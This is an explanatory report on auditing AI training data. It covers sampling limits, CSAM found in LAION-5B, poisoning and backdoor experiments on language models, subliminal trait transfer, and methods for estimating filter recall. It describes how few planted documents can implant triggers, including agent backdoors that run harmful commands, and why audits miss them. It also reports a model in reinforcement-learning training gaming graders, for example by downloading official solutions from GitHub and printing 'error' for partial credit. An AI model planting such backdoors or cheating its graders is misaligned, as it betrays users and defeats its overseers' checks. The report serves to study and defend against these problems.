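In LAION-5B and Amazon's data, the defects were too rare for a random sample of any realistic size to find. In NudeNet and Common Crawl, a sample of a few thousand items would probably have included an example, but a person might not have recognised it. Matching items against hash lists and testing logins helped with both problems, because these checks are fast enough to run on huge collections and use information that isn't visible in the item.

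### Why these cases don't give a miss rate

These cases do not show that sampled audits usually miss serious defects. Each became public because somebody suspected a particular problem and had a tool that could find it. Suppose that 100 datasets have passed a sampled audit, and that researchers later scan ten of them for CSAM and find it in four. Even if the scans made no mistakes, the audits could have missed CSAM in anywhere from four to 94 datasets. Researchers also tend to scan datasets they find suspicious, so four in ten would probably be too high an estimate for the other 90.

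Successful audits are less likely to become news, because if a team reads 500 items, notices a problem and fixes it before release, outsiders may never hear about it. Searches that find nothing also often go unreported. Hugging Face's unsuccessful search for CSAM is publicly known only because a staff member mentioned it during an online dispute. The law is another reason that little is reported about CSAM. Thiel told Hendrix that people had known about the problem in LAION-5B "to some degree", but that the evidence was anecdotal, partly because nobody could legally look for it.

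Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public. Fortune (2023) notes that the team scanned no other dataset for its report, so the result doesn't show how common CSAM is elsewhere. The Star reports that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also search their training data for CSAM. Google and OpenAI had found and reported possible CSAM, Anthropic had reported none, and Meta didn't comment on whether it had found any. Without knowing how much data each company scanned, which lists it used and how strict its threshold was, outsiders can't tell whether a low count means the data contains little CSAM or the search missed it.

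The public cases are also skewed towards defects that a program can recognise. Agencies have lists of known CSAM, and a program can test whether a key works, but there is no comparable list of subtly false medical advice or of private letters posted without permission. A dataset could contain many such documents without producing a case like LAION-5B.

Planted items can be used to test scans as well as human reviewers. To measure what share of altered copies a scan finds, a developer could add the hashes of harmless pictures to its list and plant resized and cropped versions in the corpus. This wouldn't help with images that no agency has seen, for which the Stanford team had to rely on a classifier and specialist reviewers.

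## Experiments on how few harmful items can change a model

The illegal images in LAION-5B did harm simply by being in the dataset. Most other defects matter only if they change what a trained model does. To measure this effect, researchers add known bad items to a training set and compare the resulting model with one trained on clean data.

### 250 documents

The best-known experiments concern poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a corpus to sabotage models trained on it. The planted documents give a model a backdoor, which makes it misbehave when a chosen piece of text, the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

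Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

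The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would have made large models much harder to sabotage.

The attack's success also depended mainly on the number of planted examples in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. These examples taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For Llama, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

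If 250 documents are enough whatever the size of the corpus, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 includes at least one of them falls as the corpus grows:

- In the Slovak part of FineWeb2, with 26.5 million documents, the chance is 9%.
- In the whole of FineWeb2, with 5 billion documents, it is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

For a 95% chance, a reviewer would have to read about 315,000 of the Slovak documents or about 60 million from the whole dataset. Reading the Slovak documents alone would take almost five working years. The figures for the whole dataset assume that 250 documents would still be enough to change a model trained on a corpus probably more than ten times as large as any that Souly and colleagues tested.

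Since 100 documents failed to create a backdoor, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 might have prevented it. But a saboteur could plant 2,500, and the filter would then have to catch 96% of them to leave only 100.

### Other behaviours, and training that follows

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to teach AI agents to run a harmful command on the user's computer, which is harder to teach than gibberish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from planted documents. They used only clean data for the later training that turns a raw model into a useful agent.

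The backdoor survived. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other trigger, the largest model did so on 10.5% of prompts.

But 0.1% of this corpus was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues planted only 2,500, using the weaker trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a similar run with the full amount. They ran this test once, and the rate was lower still, at 0.8%, in a run with twenty times as many planted documents, so luck clearly played a part. The figure of 250 shouldn't be applied to every kind of misbehaviour.

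A random sample would also have been more likely to include documents from the stronger attack. If the corpus had about 100 million documents, a sample of 10,000 would include about 50 of the 500,000 planted ones, but would have only a 22% chance of including any of the 2,500. Planted documents in the sample would still have been hard to recognise, because they looked like ordinary technical documents.

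The model's test scores would not have raised suspicion either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. A developer who examines the data only when a model does something surprising, as some at Google said they did, would have had no reason to check it.

Planted text can also shift a model's opinions without a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favoring one name over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In the largest model, planted text amounting to 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the promoted name from 52.5% to 63.7%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the preference fell to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model given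 the same fine-tuning.

In one study, larger models lost more of the planted preference during later training, while in the other, larger agents kept more of their backdoor. The studies differ in the planted behaviour, how it was measured and the later training, so it isn't safe to extend either trend to much larger models.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. If one document in 100,000 is false, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including a false one, and the reader would need enough medical knowledge to notice it.

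### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, one model, the teacher, passes a trait to another, the student, through data unrelated to the trait. A careful expert would find nothing to recognise in such data, whereas they could in principle recognise false medical advice or a suspicious command.

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through training data filtered to remove references to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment. A teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. Student models fine-tuned on the numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teacher models that had learned harmful behaviour also passed some of it on.

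Gisler and colleagues then tested ordinary language. They told versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the teachers, to love a particular animal and had them paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. Other models checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, students of the teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no preference. The difference was 11 points for eagles and under three for elephants and wolves, and the difference for owls could have been due to chance.

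The effect was about as strong when the teacher paraphrased insults. Students trained on thousands of insults about dolphins still came to prefer dolphins, by 18 points. A reviewer who read all 10,000 paraphrases would probably find nothing wrong, or would expect the opposite result. Reviewer sensitivity in the detection formula would then be zero, so no sample would be large enough to reveal the problem. However, the study relied on language models to check the paraphrases, so a person might have noticed a subtle difference in wording.

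Subliminal learning is also unreliable. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the owl preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1.

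The effect also depended on context. Before training, one student chose wolves 9% of the time. After training, it chose them 50% of the time when the conversation began with the same standing instructions as in its training, but only 13% of the time without them.

Other experiments suggest that the effect occurs in a range of set-ups. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new tasks tested, and proposes a way to detect and prevent it. Dubiński and colleagues passed on more complicated traits. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved at counting letters, from 27% to 60%. Another, trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

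In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed through the scores one model gave another model's answers, but only for some pairs of traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found large differences between traits. There is now strong evidence that subliminal learning can happen, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

Reading more of the data won't help with this, but knowing where it came from might, because a developer could then test the model that wrote it. Gisler and colleagues suggest both tracing the data's source and testing that model.

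### Items that do harm only in combination

Even testing the suspect data can give false reassurance. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that had instructions to answer in German. Every request for numbers came from a user called Michael. The student never answered in German.

The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. The new student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for as many steps on the first 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training steps don't explain the result.

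Their explanation is that the first 5,000 lists always combine the number task with the name, so training can't separate the two and mostly associates the German tendency with the task. The clean lists contain the task without the tendency, which leaves the name as the better predictor. A simple regression model gives the strength of the planted trait as:

- L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

P is the number of planted items, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to train the model to associate the trait with the task and with the name, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 planted items alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean items raises it to 76%. The formula is a simplification, and it does not explain why planted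 items sometimes work without clean data if there are enough of them.

In another experiment, the planted items were readable, but a reviewer could read the whole dataset and find only examples about birds. The planted items were 600 requests from someone named Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with one of 208 old-fashioned American bird names. They had little effect on their own, but after the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, a Qwen model answered Michael like a person from the 19th century 72% of the time.

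Mixing in clean data sometimes helps. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which subliminal learning almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. But a developer who finds one data source harmless on its own can't assume it will stay harmless when mixed with others.

### Bad data that did little harm, or helped

Models can tolerate a good deal of bad data. Speech recognisers trained on YODAS v3 performed best in six of seven languages when the data included the clips whose transcripts matched the audio worst.

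Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew gradually, roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

In the simplest theory, the damage is proportional to the square of that share. Corrupted text shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to its share, and when the parameters are near their best values, the error grows with the square of the shift. Cutting the share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. The real models didn't follow this rule exactly, and the relationship changed with model size and during training. Still, damage of this kind depends on the share of corrupted text, so a few hundred corrupted documents among hundreds of millions should make almost no difference.

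Some undesirable data may even be useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests:

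| Treatment after training | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic, but its toxicity was easier to reduce. Li and colleagues think this is because a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but with weak steering the two models were almost equal at this.

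The benefit shrank when the 4chan share rose much above 10%, and a developer who skips the clean-up would have a more toxic model. The study covers only one model size and one very distinctive source. Its evidence on jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, is weaker. Jailbreaks succeeded in 38.5% of attempts on the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, but with only 200 prompts that difference could be chance.

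*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), an older study, supports a similar conclusion. It found that heavy toxicity filtering produced models that wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it. Filtering for general quality, however, improved performance even though it removed more than 10% of the data, so low-quality text is not beneficial in itself.

### Why some errors average out

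Whether a model learns an error depends largely on the other relevant examples. Suppose a speech dataset has 1,000 recordings of the word "Tuesday", and 100 of the transcripts are wrong, each in a different way. The correct word appears 900 times and each wrong one appears once, so the model will learn the correct word. Even if all 100 had the same mistake, the correct word would outnumber it nine to one.

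If a dataset has only 100 recordings of a rare surname, and every transcript misspells it in the same way, the model will learn the wrong spelling because the data contains no other. Adding a million recordings of other words wouldn't correct it.

Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against what the model learns from the planted documents. This is probably one reason the number of planted documents mattered so much more than their share. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data.

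Consistent errors can also be accidental. In RVL-CDIP, so many of the "image not available" pages were labeled "advertisement" that classifiers learned the mistake. Subliminal learning may have a related cause. A single list of numbers is barely unusual, but if thousands of lists share the same slight bias, averaging them strengthens the pattern.

The effect of the faulty documents from Poison Fountain is harder to judge. If their errors are all different, many could cancel out, and we can't tell from the 68% defect rate in the sample whether they do.

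Common, scattered errors are the easiest to measure with a random sample, but they also harm models least. A few hundred consistent harmful items can do more damage, and a random sample is much more likely to miss them.

### Harm that exists whatever the model learns

Illegal images and private records can do harm without affecting a model. If a public corpus contains somebody's medical record, anyone who downloads the corpus can read it, even if no model ever repeats it. A single record is already a problem for the patient, whereas the 100 planted documents were too few to create a backdoor.

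The remedies differ too. Further training on clean data can weaken an unwanted behaviour, as it did with the preference for Citroën, but it leaves the record in the corpus. Deleting the record removes it from the developer's copy of the corpus, but not from copies that others have downloaded. Deleting the documents that planted a backdoor does not change a model already trained on them.

Some defects do both kinds of harm. For example, a model may memorise a phone number and give it to a stranger. Even if tests show that it doesn't, the number may still be in the data.

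### From laboratory models to deployed ones

Developers now train on far more data than these experiments used. A.X K2, for example, was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, more than 30 times the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues tested. They found no sign that the required number of documents rises with size, but they didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

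Hu and colleagues did include later training, but only for models of up to 4 billion parameters. Many developers also add a stage that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

Researchers also usually put the planted documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a crawler and several filters. Graf and colleagues simulated this with the filters of one public corpus. They estimate that about 0.13% of crawled web pages would both let an outsider add text and carry that text into the finished corpus. At that rate, planting 250 documents would require attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is a serious obstacle for one person working by hand but a much smaller one for someone with automated tools. The filters removed pages with planted text at almost the same rate as pages with ordinary comments,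 so they offered little protection against planted text in particular.

The conditions for subliminal learning are easier to meet by accident. Developers often train a model on text from another model, sometimes one built on the same base. Clarke and colleagues point out that some developers train a single new model on the combined outputs of several specialised models. If the specialist in one subject had an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only in that subject, and a safety test that didn't cover the subject would miss it.

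## Automated review of every item, checked by a human sample

People can't read a whole corpus, and a sample will usually miss a few hundred harmful items scattered through it. A common compromise is to have software judge every item and have people check a sample of its decisions. It usually works like this:

1. People label a sample of items as good or bad, following a written definition.
2. Developers use some of the labels to train a classifier, or to refine the instructions for a language model, and keep the rest for testing.
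3. The model scores every item in the corpus. A threshold divides the items into flagged and passed.
4. People check a random sample of the flagged items and another of the passed items.
5. The developers remove or repair the flagged items, or adjust the model and check it again on new samples.

Running a large language model over a whole web corpus is expensive, as the Slovak audit showed, so developers often have it label a sample and then train a smaller model to imitate it.

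### Why people have to check what passed

Suppose a filter flags 100,000 of 10 million documents. People read 300 of the flagged documents, chosen at random, and find that 80% are bad. The filter's precision is about 80%, so it has found about 80,000 bad documents. But its recall can't be estimated from this sample, which would look the same whether the corpus contained 80,000 bad documents or 800,000.

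People then read 300 of the 9.9 million passed documents and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the passed documents, or 99,000, could still be bad. The filter's recall could then be as low as 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 99,000), or 45%.

| Passed documents read, all clean | Reading time | Bad documents that could remain | Lowest recall | Chance of a clean sample if recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
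| 300 | 9 hours | 99,000 | 45% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 30 hours | 29,700 | 73% | 65% |
| 3,340 | 102 hours | 8,900 | 90% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 304 hours | 3,000 | 96% | 1% |

It takes about 3,340 clean documents to show that recall is at least 90%. The last column shows that even a good filter will often fail this test. A filter with 95% recall misses about 4,200 documents, and a sample of 3,340 will probably include one of them. A single miss lowers the lower limit on recall only from 90% to 85%. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad documents they read, the number that could remain doubles.

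Real filters can have the same precision and very different recall. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the poisoning service Poison Fountain, also tested eight language models on 766 Reddit posts, 112 of which people had judged toxic. GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-4-32B both had a precision of 73%, but GPT-5.4-mini found 79% of the toxic posts and GLM-4-32B found 38%. Someone who checked only the flagged posts would have rated the two models equally.

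### Estimating recall in practice

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years because they may have to find every relevant document in a huge collection. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For the 9.9 million passed documents in the example, a margin of two percentage points is 198,000 documents, more than twice as many as the filter found. If none of the 2,399 sampled documents were relevant, the uncertainty would be much smaller, but recall could still be as low as 87%.

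The error rate among passed items means little without the size of each group. *TensorBound*, a study of software faults, and a review of research on software vulnerabilities both had people recheck what they had excluded:

- In *TensorBound* (2026), two reviewers read 600 bug reports that an initial filter had excluded, and found that it had been right about 596 of them. But the estimated number of relevant reports lost was 45, compared with 264 found, so recall was only about 85%. If the 600 are treated as one random sample, recall could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.
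- For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded papers. The estimated share of wrong exclusions was 4.5%, far worse than in *TensorBound*. Yet this implied only about 21 lost papers among the exclusions nobody had reread. Since the review had kept roughly 1,500, its estimated recall was 98.6%.

The vulnerability review drew at least two papers from each of 41 categories of exclusion, then weighted the results by category size. Weighting matters just as much when people read equal numbers of rejected and passed items. *RARE* (2026), a test for search systems, used a language model to remove unsuitable items. Researchers then judged 120 items the model had rejected and 120 it had passed, and found that 69 of the rejected items and 8 of the passed ones were unsuitable. The reported recall is 69 ÷ 77, or 90%, which is right only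 if the model rejects half of all items. If it rejects a tenth, the passed group is nine times as large as the rejected group, so the 8 misses should count as 72, and recall would be about 49%.

Recall can also vary greatly between kinds of item, which a single average would not show. Zhang and colleagues used 62 text patterns to search 931,640 Reddit posts for actions against AI companies. They then sampled 2,000 posts that the search had missed and had a language model look for actions in them. The estimated recall was 100% for tools that disguise images from AI systems, which have distinctive names such as Glaze. It was 9% for attempts to opt out of training and 2% for a miscellaneous group, because people can describe these without naming any tool.

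If a keyword search selects the documents that the model reviews, recall must account for what either stage misses. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) defines recall as the share of all relevant documents in the collection that the overall effort retrieves, whatever technology it uses. If the search finds half of the relevant documents and the model catches 90% of those, overall recall is 45%. A sample drawn only from the search results would give a recall of 90%.

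Teams that repeat the check until they pass introduce another error. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns about a common routine in which lawyers sample the unreviewed documents, retrain the model if they find a relevant one, and test again. This routine is more likely to stop when a sample is too optimistic by chance. In the paper's example, a filter with 90% recall has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,340 documents without a miss. If the team tests ten times and retraining doesn't improve the filter, the chance of passing at least once is 40%.

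### Combining the model's count with human labels

Sometimes the aim is to estimate how common a defect is, not to remove it. The model's count covers every item but may be biased, whereas a random sample labelled by people is unbiased but imprecise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

- estimate = model's average over all items + average of (human label − model's label) on the random sample

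Suppose a model flags 23% of 10 million documents as spam. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 220, while human reviewers find 200 spam documents. The model wrongly flagged 35 and missed 15, so its count is 20 too high, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting those 2 points from 23% gives a combined estimate of 21%. The sample alone gives 20%. The combined estimate is higher because the sample happened to contain slightly less spam-like text than the corpus, and using the model's full count corrects for that.

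The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus:

- 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors ÷ n + variance of the model's labels ÷ N)

Here n is the number of items that people labelled and N is the number that only the model labelled. N is usually so large that the second term hardly matters. With human labels alone, the first term would contain the variance of the labels instead of the variance of the model's errors, so the model helps when its errors vary less than the labels do. In the spam example, the margin falls from 2.5 percentage points to 1.4. Without the model, people would have to label about 3,200 documents to get the same precision.

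Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long used this formula for averages, calling it the "difference estimator".

#### Why this does little for rare defects

When a defect is rare, the variance of the human labels is about equal to its prevalence, and the variance of the model's errors is about equal to the model's error rate. The model therefore narrows the interval only if it makes fewer mistakes than there are bad items. If one document in 10,000 is bad, a model that is right 99.9% of the time makes ten mistakes for every bad document, and the combined interval would be about three times as wide as the one from human labels alone.

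Suppose one document in 10,000 is bad, the model catches 90% of the bad documents, and people recheck every flag so that no false alarms remain. The model then misses one bad document in every 100,000 documents. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including a missed document. Otherwise, the correction from the sample is zero, and the standard formula gives an interval that is far too narrow because it uses the sample's error rate of zero as the true rate.

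*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of this kind on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the payments labelled, nominal 95% intervals from both prediction-powered inference and a plain random sample covered the true fraud rate 92.1% of the time. Three other methods used the model to choose which payments people should label, and their intervals covered the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time.

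Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's confident mistakes made this worse. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the model-guided methods were unlikely to select them. When a sample included none of these 39, both the estimated fraud rate and the estimated uncertainty could be too low. A reviewer who checks only the passed documents closest to the filter's threshold could have the same problem. They would probably find more misses per hour, but they wouldn't see the documents the model was most wrong about.

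A later version of the method reduces the model's influence when its labels correspond poorly to the human ones. According to *PPI++* (2023), this always improves on human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples, because the same human labels are also used to estimate how good the model is. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.03 for 1,000, so a moderately good model will usually help if people label a few hundred items. The exact threshold is different for yes-or-no labels.

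### How well models find wrong labels

Automated review can also look for wrong labels by flagging items where a model trained on the existing labels confidently disagrees with them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller made this approach well known in 2021, when they applied it to ten popular test sets and had crowd workers check the flagged items. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The workers checked only flagged items, so the average error rate of 3.3% was a lower limit.

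Such a limit can be far below the truth. In RVL-CDIP, the flagged pages included less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

Language models can look for wrong labels without first being trained on the labels. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) used them to check MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and text passages for training search engines, for relevant passages that the data treated as irrelevant. A manual spot check of a few flagged items found that the model was sometimes wrong. One query asked which of two named publications was a food magazine, and the model accepted passages about other food magazines. Sometimes the original answer was wrong, giving 1997 instead of 1917 for the start of professional ice hockey. Often the query was so vague that many passages were reasonable answers. The spot check doesn't provide an error rate, but it is a good reason not to count every disagreement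 as a wrong label.

### Language models compared with people

How well a language model can replace a human reviewer depends on the defect. For toxicity, the best model Zhang and colleagues tested had a kappa of 0.72 with the final human labels. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, the three annotators had an agreement of 0.69 before they discussed the posts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest the model was about as consistent as a person.

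The result was very different for the faulty text and code from Poison Fountain, where the best of six models reached 0.57, although the people had agreed almost perfectly. A plausible reason is that a reader can judge a post's tone from its words alone, but has to know or look up which programming functions exist to recognise one that doesn't.

The choice of model matters too. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini decide whether a post described an action against AI, its kappa with human labels was 0.87. Five models from other companies, given the same instructions, reached 0.59 at most. A team that reads about a successful test and then uses a cheaper model should therefore repeat the test on that model.

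Precision also changes with prevalence. Toxic posts made up 15% of the test, and GPT-5-mini found 98% of them at a precision of 50%, which means it wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless posts. If toxic posts made up 1% of a corpus and the model had the same error rates, its precision would be about 6%.

Developers sometimes rely on a filter for a job it wasn't built for. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality filter that removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had classified as harmful. Removing 45% of sentences at random would have kept only 55% of the harmful ones. This is strong evidence that low quality and harmfulness are different things, though it isn't a true measure of the quality filter's recall for harmful sentences, because the other filters make mistakes too.

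### Rules that check every training session

Automated review can use rules instead of a model's judgement. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe audits of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program grades each attempt. They trained a model in 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grader, and looked for graders that the model could fool, answers it could find, and tasks that didn't work.

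Every one to three days, they extracted a record from each of 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions. A record contained the results of the model's actions, its rewards and any errors. Their checks looked for:

- results that should be impossible, such as a session that ended more than once
- sessions lost to crashes
- suspicious commands, such as opening the grader's files or downloading code from the site where the original solution was published
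- large groups of sessions with exactly the same score.

They also reconstructed the work behind the three best sessions in each environment to see what it really did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the whole run, they made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. The most widespread cheating problem was that 60 environments revealed the correct answer to the model in some form, such as in an error message.

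Some of these problems would be hard to notice by reading sessions one at a time. In one environment, the model had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Printing "error" for every input earned 28.74 points, 75% of the best honest score. One session with that score might have looked like an ordinary, fairly good attempt. But 53 of 225 sessions ended with a score of exactly 28.74, and a program can easily count them.

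Closing one loophole often led the model to another. In one environment, the model could find the official solution in the project's history. After Zarov and colleagues removed it, the model downloaded the solution from GitHub instead in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Some of the stricter checks also blocked honest work. Confirming each finding kept precision high, but the audits didn't include a random sample of sessions that had passed every check, so their recall is unknown.

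### Checkers with the same blind spots

The main objection to having models review data is that a model may share the mistakes it is supposed to find, as happened in RVL-CDIP. Gopinath and colleagues call this problem circularity and sum it up with a new question, "Is my checker's data good?"

Adding a second model may not help. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 blatant defects and 1,000 subtle ones. Two models each find 800 of the blatant defects, including 640 that both find, and neither finds any of the subtle ones. Since the second model found 640 of the first model's 800, its recall appears to be 80%. Dividing the 800 defects it found by 80% gives an estimated total of 1,000, half the true number. The estimate is too low because the calculation assumes that the models make independent mistakes, when both miss all the subtle defects.

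*DEMUN* (2026), which searched 4 million scanned pages for printed or written music, acknowledges this limit. To estimate how many pages their filter missed, the researchers retrained it from a different random starting point and counted how many of 1,507 known music pages the new version missed. They describe the result as only the "non-systematic component" of the misses. If both versions miss an unusual kind of notation, the comparison can't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues' check of 2,000 Reddit posts has a similar weakness, because the same model judged both those posts and the original search results.

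#### Human samples that don't depend on the model

The most direct remedy is for people to judge a random sample without seeing the model's verdict, which can overturn the model's findings. In the Slovak audit by Šuppa and colleagues, the speaker's blind labels supported six of the agents' seven rules. The seventh was supposed to find a network of machine-translated pages, but the speaker judged only one of 14 pages defective.

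Hong and colleagues came across a test of CommonPool's face detector in the same way. They had used text to find 142 images linked to a named person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. People saw faces in 139 of the images, and the detector had marked a face in 119, which implies a recall of about 86%. Because they searched by text, the set could include faces that no detector would recognise, unlike the comparison with Amazon's detector. But pictures of named people probably show larger and clearer faces than average, so the detector's recall over the whole collection may be lower.

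If the defect is rare, however, an independent sample will usually contain none of the items that the model missed.

#### Planted and known test items

Reviewers can test a filter on known bad items, however rare the defect is. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) tested a language model's instructions on about 200 harmful web pages that the researchers had collected while defining categories of harm. The model caught all of them, and then narrowed a million random pages to about 50,000. If the 200 had been a random sample of harmful pages, a perfect score would suggest that recall was at least 98.5%. But the researchers had already found these pages, and harmful pages that are harder to find may also be harder for the model to recognise.

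Zhang and colleagues similarly ran Poison Fountain's output through published filters. The filters used in building the code model StarCoder2 let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. About two thirds of the Poison Fountain code was faulty, so the filters evidently weren't removing code for being wrong. Another test used pages from crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Only 16.4% of these pages passed at first, but 91.9% passed after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The first result alone would have made the filters seem quite good at recognising nonsense.

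Zarov and colleagues recommend the same approach for graders. They submit answers that are empty, constant or always wrong, and check that each scores about zero. They also found one program that had memorised the outputs for a set of public test programs. It gave the right answer for all 518 altered versions of those programs, because only names and spacing had changed. When they changed the structure too, it failed on 98.6%. Test items have to differ from known examples in more than surface details, or a program that has memorised those examples can still pass.

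#### Checks that use no model

Hash matching and simple rules don't learn from the corpus, so they can't pick up its mistakes. But they miss cases that the people writing them didn't anticipate, as with the list of patterns that found only 9% of opt-out attempts.

Some rules also depend on models indirectly, such as the Slovak rules that use classifiers' language scores. If a classifier gives a Czech page a high score for Slovak, a rule that flags low scores will miss the page.
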